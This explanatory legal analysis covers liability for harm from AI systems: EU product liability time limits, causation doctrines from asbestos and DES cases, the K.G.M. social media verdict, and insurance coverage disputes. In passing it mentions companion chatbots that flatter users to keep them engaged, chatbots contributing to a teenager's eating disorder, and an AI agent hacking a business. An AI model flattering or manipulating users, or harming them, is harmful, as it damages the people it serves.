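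Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the European Union treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so a rejected job applicant has to rely on other laws.

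The time limits work as follows:

| Period | Starts | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | When the person knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | Every claim |
| 10 years | When the product reached the market or entered service | Every claim, unless the exception below applies |
| 25 years | The same date | People who could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was latent |

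If someone substantially modifies the product, the two longer periods for the modified product run from the date it became available in its new form. A person who starts proceedings in time keeps the claim, however long the case takes.

The three-year clock is more favorable to victims than the rule in *Kubrick*, because it does not start until the person could have known about the defect as well as the injury. The 25-year period covers fewer cases than it seems to, because it depends on "the latency of a personal injury". In the Council of the European Union's text, the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the Directive) refer to symptoms that medical evidence shows are slow to emerge. A dormant fault is a latent defect, not a latent injury. If a surgical robot works safely for twelve years and then cuts an artery, the injury is obvious within seconds. On the natural reading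 of the text, the patient had ten years from the robot's arrival on the market to bring a claim, and that period ended two years before the operation.

The patient might still sue for negligence under national law, since the Directive does not affect such claims. But the long extension was designed for harm like asbestos disease and will do little for the AI harms that differ most from it.

### What continuing control changes

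Under the 1985 Directive, courts largely judged a product as it was when it left the factory. The new Directive extends that assessment to the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to supply software updates is enough to count as control. A court deciding whether the product was defective takes into account when that control ended.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. The recitals extend this to machine-learning algorithms, so a developer whose model learns something dangerous years later can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe when it was sold.

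Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The Directive keeps this defence available even when the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, because its exception for software removes only the defence about later defects. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, tells companies that they lose both defences in that situation. The difference could decide a case about late-surfacing harm, since a developer will often argue that no test available in 2027 would have found the fault. The Directive makes that argument harder, however, because knowledge that arrives while the product is still under the manufacturer's control also counts.

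Finland's draft law gives manufacturers no such defence, according to the survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Croatia, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and several others chose to keep the defence.

### Where the Directive is in force

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

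In October, Germany became at least the fourth country to adopt a law implementing the Directive. Its parliament passed the law on the 8th, and the government published it on the 27th. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's Austrian blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would start on 1 January 2027, with the final vote planned for 25 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Northern Ireland also has to implement the Directive, although it is outside the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out.

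A delay matters to victims because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the national law is late, a court will read the older law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the loss the delay caused. The older law had the same three-year and ten-year periods but no 25-year extension, and lawyers disagreed over whether it covered software.

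### Do updates keep restarting the clock?

Developers change some AI systems every week, so restarting the expiry period with each update would in practice remove the deadline. Under the Directive, a substantial modification restarts the period, but according to the recitals, lesser updates do not. A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

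A security patch does not restart the period for bringing a claim, but an update that turns a scheduling assistant into one that recommends drug doses almost certainly does. If a system changes substantially through continuous learning, the new period starts when that change happens, and someone will have to work out the date from whatever logs remain. A substantial modification can also bring a product from before December 2026 under the new rules, because the law then treats it as a new product.

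The general test gives developers a reason to foresee as much as possible, because the more future changes a developer describes in its first risk assessment, the fewer will count as substantial. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

A more serious gap is that the ten-year period can end before the fault exists. Suppose a developer launches a cloud service in January 2027 and makes only modest updates for eleven years. In 2038 one of these updates, too small to be a substantial modification, introduces a fault that injures a user the same week. Because the developer controlled the software, it cannot use the fault's later appearance as a defence. But the ten years ended in January 2037. The user might argue that the update was itself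 a product with its own date, or that her ten years began when her hospital received the software. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the recitals. The second is stronger for boxed goods, where each item reaches the market separately, than for a single service running in a data centre. No court has yet had to decide whether either argument succeeds.

Under American aviation law, the 18-year deadline for claims over small aircraft restarts when someone fits a new part, but only for claims that the new part caused the accident. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a federal appeals court treated the flight manual as a part, so a harmful revision could start its own 18-year period. Applied to AI, that rule would give each update its own ten-year deadline without reviving claims about the rest of the system, but claimants would have to prove which update harmed them.

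### Nuclear accidents and American bills

The same problem arose in nuclear liability, because radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. The 1960 Paris Convention and the 1963 Vienna Convention generally barred claims brought more than ten years after the accident. A 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention and a 2004 protocol to the Paris Convention extended the limit to 30 years for death and personal injury, but kept it at ten years for other damage. Private insurers were reluctant to cover the added years, and some governments agreed to cover that risk themselves.

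The nuclear limit is 30 years, compared with the EU's 25, but its starting point matters more. It runs from the accident, so a claim can't expire before the accident happens. If a reactor leaked after operating for 40 years, the neighbours would still have 30 years to claim. The same starting point would preserve the claim of the patient with the cut artery.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear liability, among other models, for AI harm that crosses borders. Tran classes reactor accidents as comparatively simple risks whose effects take a long time to unfold, and argues that AI creates many more kinds of risk. This difference affects the deadline for claims, which can run from the date of a reactor leak. Harm from a year of chatbot conversations has no single accident from which to count, so the law would need another starting point, such as the last day of use.

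The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so state deadlines usually apply. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, a bill that would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. Congress needs to specify in any such law when the time limit starts. If it creates a new civil claim without a deadline, a general federal statute allows four years from the day the claim "accrues", and the parties would have to argue over whether that means the day of injury or of discovery. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to add a discovery rule to a debt-collection law that counted from the date of the violation.

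### The dosing case under the Directive

The developer released the dosing adviser on 1 January 2027, just over three weeks after the new rules began, so the Directive covers both versions. We assume that the hospitals are in countries whose national law is in force by then, and that the January 2029 change is also a substantial modification under the Directive. For the original version, the ordinary expiry date is the start of 2037 and the extended one is the start of 2052. For the modified version, the dates are the start of 2039 and the start of 2054.

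Which date applies depends on what each patient could have known, and when:

| Patient | Last chance to sue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original version; learns of the injury, the defect and the developer in December 2031 | December 2034 | Three years from knowledge |
| Original version; diagnosis in 2031, but no sign of a defect until June 2035 | Start of 2037 | The ten years end before the three |
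| Original version; first symptoms and full knowledge in June 2040 | June 2043 | Latent injury, so the limit is 2052 |
| Modified version; diagnosis in 2031, but no sign of a defect until June 2035 | June 2038 | Three years from knowledge, inside the 2039 limit |
| Modified version; first symptoms and full knowledge in June 2052 | Start of 2054 | The 25 years end before the three |

The patients diagnosed in December 2031 will probably never benefit from the 25-year period. They were diagnosed five years before the ten-year period ended, so the latency of their injury did not stop them from suing in time. This holds even if the defect stays hidden until 2038, because the exception covers only delays caused by the latency of the injury. A patient diagnosed in November 2036 would have a few weeks to find a lawyer, and a court might have to decide whether that patient had been able to sue.

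Anyone who took doses from both versions will want to blame the later one, because that gives them two more years to sue. The developer will reply that their kidneys were already failing in 2027. The developer has to assume that somebody could sue as late as the start of 2054, twenty-four years after it withdrew the product and long after the AI Act allows it to discard the technical documentation. Its insurance policies may set much shorter deadlines for reporting those claims.

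## Proving the cause and dividing responsibility among companies

A claimant who sues in time must still prove that the defendant caused the injury. Courts usually require the claimant to show that the injury probably would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test is easy to apply if a lorry driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, because the leg would not have been broken if the driver had stopped.

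The test gives odd results when the evidence is statistical. The scan-reading tool described earlier missed 50 patients' tumours in a year, 30 of them because its performance had declined. Each patient can show a 60 percent chance of being one of the 30, so all 50 should win, including the 20 whom the decline did not affect. If the tool had missed only 30 tumours, 10 of them because of the decline, each patient could show only a 33 percent chance of having been harmed by it, and all 30 should lose. American courts in drug and chemical cases often reduce the test to a rule of thumb that the exposure must at least double the risk. A developer whose product raises a risk by 80 percent could injure hundreds of people and owe nothing, unless a patient's own file contains stronger evidence of the cause than the statistics do.

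When several companies could be to blame, the test can defeat a claim that everyone agrees deserves to succeed. Suppose three companies each exposed a worker to the same kind of dust for ten years, and dust from one of them caused his cancer. Each company can argue that the dust that caused it probably came from one of the other two.

### Employers who all raised the risk

English courts faced this problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). More than one employer had carelessly exposed Mr Fairchild to asbestos, and he died of mesothelioma. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so the Court of Appeal rejected his widow's claim. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision. It held that each employer was liable because each had materially increased his risk of the disease, and that his widow could recover full damages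 from any of them.

Lord Bingham pointed out that two careless employers would both have escaped liability, although a single careless employer would have had to pay. Lord Hoffmann added that the duty to protect workers from asbestos would mean little if only people who had worked for a single employer could enforce it.

The Lords confined the rule to cases that met six requirements. AI claims have most trouble with the requirement that the court be able to rule out other kinds of cause. Mesothelioma cases can meet it because the disease almost always comes from asbestos. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The Lords therefore refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible.

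Four years after *Fairchild*, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords reconsidered how much each employer should pay. The dead man had breathed asbestos while working for a company that was now insolvent, for a company that Corus had taken over, and for himself. A majority held that an employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that making a company pay in full is fair when it caused the harm but not when it only might have.

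The ruling left victims to bear the loss when an employer had become insolvent. Unions and members of Parliament objected, and within three months the Compensation Act 2006 restored full liability, but only for mesothelioma. *Barker* still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied *Fairchild* to a man's lung cancer but made the defendants pay only for their share of his asbestos exposure, about 35 percent.

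An injury that gets worse with each exposure, such as asbestosis or the kidney damage in the dosing case, is easier to divide. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man with asbestosis had spent about half his exposed years working for the defendant, and the court awarded him 75 percent of his damages. If a hospital had used two rival dosing advisers in turn, a judge could divide the damages in a similar way. The evidence would be better, because old blood tests would show how much kidney function the patient lost under each adviser.

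Psychological harm fits *Fairchild* poorly. Suppose a teenager uses three companion chatbots for a year each and then develops an eating disorder. The three companies may all have increased the same risk, but eating disorders have many causes, so a court would probably treat the case like *Wilsher*. If an English court did extend *Fairchild* to this case, each company would still owe only its *Barker* share, because the 2006 Act does not apply. If one of the companies had closed by then, the teenager would lose that company's share.

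### Paying by market share

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and one pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither could.

The same court found this answer too harsh when about 200 companies could have caused the harm. Judith Sindell blamed a tumour she developed as an adult on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. The companies had all made DES from a common formula, and nobody could establish which one had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court let Sindell sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

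Over many cases, a company that sold 20 percent of identical pills probably caused about 20 percent of the injuries. If it pays 20 percent of every award, its total bill roughly matches the harm it did, even though it pays some people it never hurt. In 1988 the court confirmed that each maker owes only its own share, so if makers of a tenth of the pills have disappeared, the victim loses a tenth of the award.

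Dividing responsibility by market share depends on the products being equally dangerous. Most American courts refused to use market shares for asbestos because products contained different types and amounts of fibre. Some states' highest courts, including those of Illinois and Missouri, rejected the method even for DES.

AI models differ from one another far more than asbestos products did. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's own models varied almost as much, from 8 percent for GPT-4o to 90 percent for GPT-5.2, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77 percent. A company's share of users is therefore a poor measure of its share of the injuries.

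A court could weight each company's market share by the measured risk of its product. Suppose one chatbot handles 70 percent of conversations and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, while its rival handles 30 percent and does so in nine of every 1,000. Weighting by risk would change the split of damages from 70 to 30 to about 21 to 79. But the court would need to test the versions people used, and the developers may not have kept them.

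*Sindell* fits better when many deployers resell one model, for example as forty therapy apps with different names. Even then, a user who has forgotten which app they used would need *Sindell*'s market-share theory only to sue the deployers, because they can sue the model's developer without it. Each deployer would argue that its instructions and filters made its app safer than the others, which would be true for some.

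### Substantial factors and single fibres

American courts more often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases the judge also tells jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies as part of the substantial-factor test.

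California relaxed the test for causation in asbestos cancer cases in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). A claimant can meet it by showing that exposure to the defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in the risk of cancer. The claimant does not have to trace the fibres that caused the tumour, so the result is close to *Fairchild*.

Claimants' experts then testified that every exposure to asbestos, however small, was a substantial factor in causing the disease. Many courts rejected this. In *Betz v. Pneumo Abex* (2012), Pennsylvania's highest court found that an expert could not call one fibre among millions a substantial cause while accepting that the disease depends on the dose. In *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), a brake mechanic's case, Texas's highest court required evidence of the approximate dose from each defendant's product. It applied that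 approach to mesothelioma in 2014. Other courts look at how often, how regularly and how closely the claimant worked with the product.

An expert in a chatbot case could easily repeat the mistake in *Betz* by testifying that each of a user's 20,000 messages was a substantial cause of the user's breakdown. It would be better to estimate the effect of the whole year's use. Account histories can help with this by showing how many hours someone spent with each company's product, a record of exposure that asbestos workers almost never had. That evidence can also defeat a claim, as it did for one of the California social media plaintiffs in 2026.

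### The K.G.M. verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first American trial over injury from addictive social media design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, blamed features such as endless feeds for injuries that included depression and anxiety. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told jurors that as a child she was on social media "all day long", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Her case concerned feeds and recommendations rather than chatbots, but it is the closest any jury has come to finding the cause of a digital injury that built up over years.

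The judge asked the jurors seven questions about each company, recorded in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Two were whether the company had been negligent in the design or operation of its platform and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings, ending with whether the failure to warn was also a substantial factor in causing that harm. The jurors answered yes to all fourteen questions.

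Meta had argued that the plaintiff's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* explains that this was not enough because she had to prove only that social media was a substantial factor, so the jurors could find for her even if they accepted that her home life had hurt her too. The jurors were not unanimous, according to her lawyers (cited in Yuan, 2026), but a California civil verdict needs only nine of twelve.

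None of the fourteen questions was about when the injury began or which feature caused it. Her lawyers did not have to prove either, and they might well have failed given more than a decade of use. But the verdict doesn't help anyone who later has to assign the harm to particular years.

The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Beasley Allen, one of the law firms that represented her, notes in *First Social Media Bellwether Trial Ends in $6 Million Verdict* that TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial and that the jury heard no evidence against them. The percentages therefore compare only Meta and YouTube, and do not show that YouTube did 30 percent of all the harm.

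Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and Google a new trial on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared," according to the ruling as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. This finding also affects the companies' main legal defence, Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If an appeals court decides that the posts caused the harm, the companies could win. Both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In a separate case, a Delaware court has ruled that Meta's insurers need not pay to defend it against such suits.

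The next plaintiff, a Florida boy, dropped his case against Meta in July without receiving any money from it, although the other three companies had settled with him. Meta had argued that he averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and had opened his accounts about six months before suing. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), one lawyer said that so little use would make it much harder to blame a design feature. Meta was making the same argument about dose that asbestos defendants made, with exact figures. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*.

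### Running the but-for test on a computer

Besides helping to date an injury, saved versions and logs can let an investigator repeat the event with the fault removed. A court applying the but-for test has to imagine that same scenario. Suppose the logs show that the dosing adviser recommended 400 milligrams for a patient in 2028, and a corrected copy recommends 250 for the same patient. The investigator then knows that the fault raised the recommended dose by 150 milligrams.

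The court still needs to know what difference the advice made to the patient. The doctor might have prescribed 400 milligrams anyway, or ignored the recommendation. If the doctor's prescriptions before 2027 clustered around 250 milligrams, the patient has a strong case.

Replaying works for a dose, a scan or a job application because each output depends on an input the investigator can supply again. It fails for a long relationship with a chatbot because a different reply on the third day might have changed what the user wrote on the fourth, so the remaining months of the log can't show what would have happened.

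When a product sends different requests to different companies' models, a good log can also show which model answered. In the dosing case, the developer supplied both versions, so a patient can win without proving which one did the damage, although the version still affects the deadline and the insurance. If the hospital had made the 2029 modification itself, the version would matter much more, because it would determine whether the developer or the hospital was responsible.

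### Hilbert's layers

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to divide responsibility once the defendants are known. Machine learning always starts with an objective that people chose, the argument runs, and more human choices follow. Hilbert sorts these into five layers and would assign responsibility according to how specifically each party intended the kind of output that did the harm, and how foreseeable that harm was. Applied to the dosing case, the layers look like this:

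| Layer | Choice in the dosing case | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the adviser tries to achieve, such as fast recovery | Developer and its investors |
| Training | Which patients' records it learns from | Developer |
| Deployment | Which wards use it, with what warnings and limits | Hospital, perhaps with the developer |
| Use | What the doctor enters and whether to follow the advice | Doctor |
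| Care after release | Whether anyone checks patients' kidneys and acts on the results | Hospital and doctor; arguably the developer too |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. If the parties' contributions can't be separated, Hilbert would keep joint liability.

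Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The maker chooses the shape of the die, and so is responsible for the risks that come with it, even though the maker doesn't choose which side lands up. This is a good reply to a developer who says nobody could have predicted the model's exact words. The fifth layer also helps with late-surfacing harm, because a company that could have noticed the damage in its second year has a weaker excuse for letting it continue into the third.

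The framework doesn't turn any of this into percentages, so two judges could agree on every fact in the table and still divide the loss differently, one 80 to 20 and the other 50 to 50. Hilbert accepts that supply chains with many companies are an open problem and points to the American Superfund law on toxic waste as a model, saying it makes each polluter liable for its share. Superfund is harsher than that, because courts usually hold each polluter liable for the whole clean-up unless that polluter proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

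*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) provides an example of such proof. Two railways owned 19 percent of a polluted site and had leased their part to the polluter for 45 percent of the time it operated. Chemicals spilled on that part accounted for about two thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6 percent, raised the result by half to allow for error, and made the railways pay 9 percent of the cleanup costs. The Supreme Court upheld this. A hospital could offer a similar calculation if it had used a faulty system on a tenth of its patients for two of the five years the system was on the market. This would be easier to check than an estimate of anyone's intentions.

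Grading responsibility by specific intention can also work against victims. The person who types a prompt usually has the most specific intention of anyone involved, and with a companion chatbot that person may also be the victim. Hilbert would consider the user's age and any missing safeguards, but a defendant's lawyer could easily use the framework to blame the user.

Hilbert overstates the legal support from *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), describing it as holding a company liable for AI job screening when the ruling only let the applicant's claim go ahead. Hilbert also discloses having testified as an expert in litigation over social media and AI, and thanks the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center. That firm represents K.G.M., according to its *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). These points don't make Hilbert's argument wrong, but a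 judge would want to hear from the other side.

### How the new EU Directive eases proof

Under Directive 2024/2853, the product liability law that governs the patients' claims in the dosing case, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is as hard to interpret as model weights.

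The Directive also tells courts to presume some facts:

| If the claimant shows that... | the court presumes... |
|---|---|
| the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | a defect |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | a defect |
| an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | a defect |
| the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | that the defect caused the damage |
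| proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | whichever is both hard to prove and likely |

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last should help AI claimants most. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and under them the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. How much the presumption helps will depend on what courts take "likely" to mean. It may add little in Ireland, where a claimant ordinarily needs to show only that something is more likely than not, but it could matter a great deal in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced.

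The disclosure rule has a gap when claims come late. A defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If it lawfully deleted its logs after six months and the claim arrives five years later, it has no logs to hand over and will argue that it hasn't broken the rule. The recitals let a court presume a defect when a product lacks the logging equipment the law requires, but that is different from having the equipment and later deleting its records.

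National law has to decide what happens when either of two rival companies' products may have caused the harm, because the Directive doesn't. But once two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly liable, and neither can reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also made a mistake. A developer therefore can't pay a patient less on the grounds that the hospital was careless too, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

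### The argument over a separate AI liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for claims that the Directive doesn't cover. This AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law, including over discrimination. Courts would have presumed that a relevant fault had caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and showed that the output had caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

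The withdrawal of the AI liability proposal divided the European Parliament in a debate on AI on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

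Opinion doesn't split exactly along party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. The AI Act sets safety duties and fines, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages. Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example because the new product liability rules already treat software that burns down a house much like a charger that does. Another law would most help people the product rules leave out, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased tool or a business hacked by an AI agent during a test. The applicant would have to prove the employer's or supplier's fault years later with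 whatever records remained, and the withdrawn proposal would have made that easier.

### When one company can't pay

Suppose a court awards a victim $1 million and finds the developer 60 percent responsible, the deployer 30 percent and a data supplier 10 percent. The deployer is insolvent and uninsured, so it can't pay its $300,000. This unpaid part is called an orphan share, and who bears it depends on the rule on joint liability.

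| Rule | Developer pays | Data supplier pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability: each company owes only its own share | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint liability, with the orphan share then divided 60 to 10 | $857,143 | $142,857 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint liability only for companies at least half responsible | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under full joint liability, the victim could collect the whole $1 million from the data supplier, which would then have to recover $857,143 from the developer. The third rule resembles the compromise that several American states have adopted. California instead makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress, which can be most of the award in a psychological injury case.

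The choice matters more if the developer has also gone bankrupt. The victim then receives $100,000 under both separate liability and the third rule. Under full joint liability, the data supplier owes the whole $1 million, although it bears only a tenth of the fault. Asbestos lawyers pursued minor defendants for this reason once the main manufacturers were bankrupt. A small AI supplier can expect the same treatment if harm from a product surfaces after its developer has closed. The supplier's contract may require the developer to reimburse it, but by then the supplier would be seeking that money from a bankrupt company.

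## Deciding which years of insurance respond

A developer that owes money for an old injury will ask its past insurers to pay. Under an ordinary occurrence policy, the insurer pays what the developer legally owes because of bodily injury or property damage, but only if an accident caused the harm and the harm happened during the policy period. Asbestos lawyers argued mostly about the policy period requirement, but AI developers will have to argue about the others too. In the largest insurance case so far over a digital product, the insurers won on the accident requirement.

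### Was there an accident?

Standard policies cover harm from an "occurrence", which they define as an accident, including repeated exposure to harmful conditions. The ruling that most worries technology companies is *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*. The Delaware Superior Court held on 27 February 2026 that Meta's insurers do not have to defend the company against lawsuits over social media addiction. The lawsuits include about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 by school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states.

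An insurer usually has to pay for its customer's lawyers if the allegations might lead to a judgment that the policy covers. It is harder to show that the policy covers a particular judgment, so a company that loses on defence costs has little hope of getting the insurer to pay damages. Meta's insurers had sold it policies for various years between 2004 and 2023. Rennie did not have to decide which years the children's injuries fell in, because no policy applied without an accident.

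Both sides agreed that California law governed, and Rennie took a two-step test from it. The court first checks whether the complaints allege anything other than deliberate conduct. If they don't, it checks whether some unexpected and independent event produced the harm. Meta pointed out that many of the complaints alleged negligence. Rennie relied instead on the facts alleged, that Meta had designed its features to keep young people engaged, and considered that conduct deliberate whether or not Meta meant to hurt anyone. A misprint in an advertisement or a landscaper's slip with a chainsaw, by contrast, would have been inadvertent.

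Meta also argued that other people's posts had caused the harm. Rennie replied that the platforms were built to deliver such posts, and compared Meta to an opioid distributor that had blamed doctors and pharmacists for addiction.

Meta's best argument came from an asbestos case in which a California appeals court distinguished between a manufacturer that knows its product might hurt people and one that knows harm is practically certain. Rennie recorded this argument but did not answer it directly. Asbestos companies deliberately put asbestos in their insulation and sold it. If a deliberate design decision rules out an accident, insurers could have used the same reasoning to avoid paying for much of the asbestos disease they covered.

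Lawyers for policyholders make a similar objection. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, argue that companies buy insurance mainly for unintended results, and that the ruling could remove cover for those results whenever a business decision led to them. They add that courts may confine the ruling to products designed to hold people's attention. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) points out that most courts accept an unintended result of an intended act as an occurrence, and says it is unclear why software design should be treated differently from other design. Another policyholder lawyer, Tae Andrews, told Insurance Journal in *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) that Delaware's courts have been "hollowing out" the duty to defend.

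These lawyers' clients would benefit from a different rule, but the objection is a good one, since almost every product is deliberately designed. The ruling makes more sense on a narrower reading. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) stresses that the injuries allegedly resulted from what Meta was trying to achieve, which was more engagement by children. On that reading, a car maker whose brakes fail would still have cover, because it didn't intend to sell faulty brakes.

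On 6 March, Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. After the K.G.M. jury found it negligent later that month, Meta added that the verdict showed a reasonable jury could regard its conduct as accidental. Rennie refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), issued on 13 May, because under California law a company can be negligent without causing an "accident". But the order allowed an immediate appeal, and on 11 June Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

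Recamara (2026) reported in August, in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, that the legal theory was spreading well beyond Meta. Google has won the right to have its own dispute over similar suits heard in California, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*. A California court may therefore decide whether Rennie read California law correctly.

In the meantime, a developer's cover may depend on how the victims' lawyers describe what went wrong. If they allege that the dosing adviser confused two units of measurement, the fault resembles an accidental error, such as a misprint. If they allege that the developer trained it to aim for fast recovery and accepted that this would mean higher doses, the insurer will cite *Hartford*. A companion chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking is even closer to Meta's case. Victims often need the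 insurance money as much as the developer does, so their lawyers have a reason to allege a mistake where the facts support one.

A company should give its insurer any evidence of a programming error early. Under Rennie's May order, the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurer knew when the company first asked for help. Evidence that emerges two years into the lawsuit may come too late to recover the defence costs.

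### Is it bodily injury or property damage?

Kidney damage is a bodily injury. Psychological harm is harder to classify, because standard policies define bodily injury as "bodily injury, sickness or disease" and do not mention mental harm. Most American courts have held that distress alone does not qualify. New York's highest court disagreed in *Lavanant v. General Accident* (1992), a case about tenants whose ceiling had collapsed, reasoning that an ordinary person would include mental illness in "sickness". That same year, New Jersey's highest court took a middle position in *Voorhees v. Preferred Mutual*, holding that a teacher's distress counted because it had caused headaches, stomach pains and nausea.

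Most courts would probably accept an eating disorder or self-harm as bodily injury, but not loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. A court that requires physical symptoms may also date the injury from the first symptom. If a teenager becomes depressed in 2028 and starts losing weight in 2030, the insurer that covered 2028 could argue that no bodily injury happened that year.

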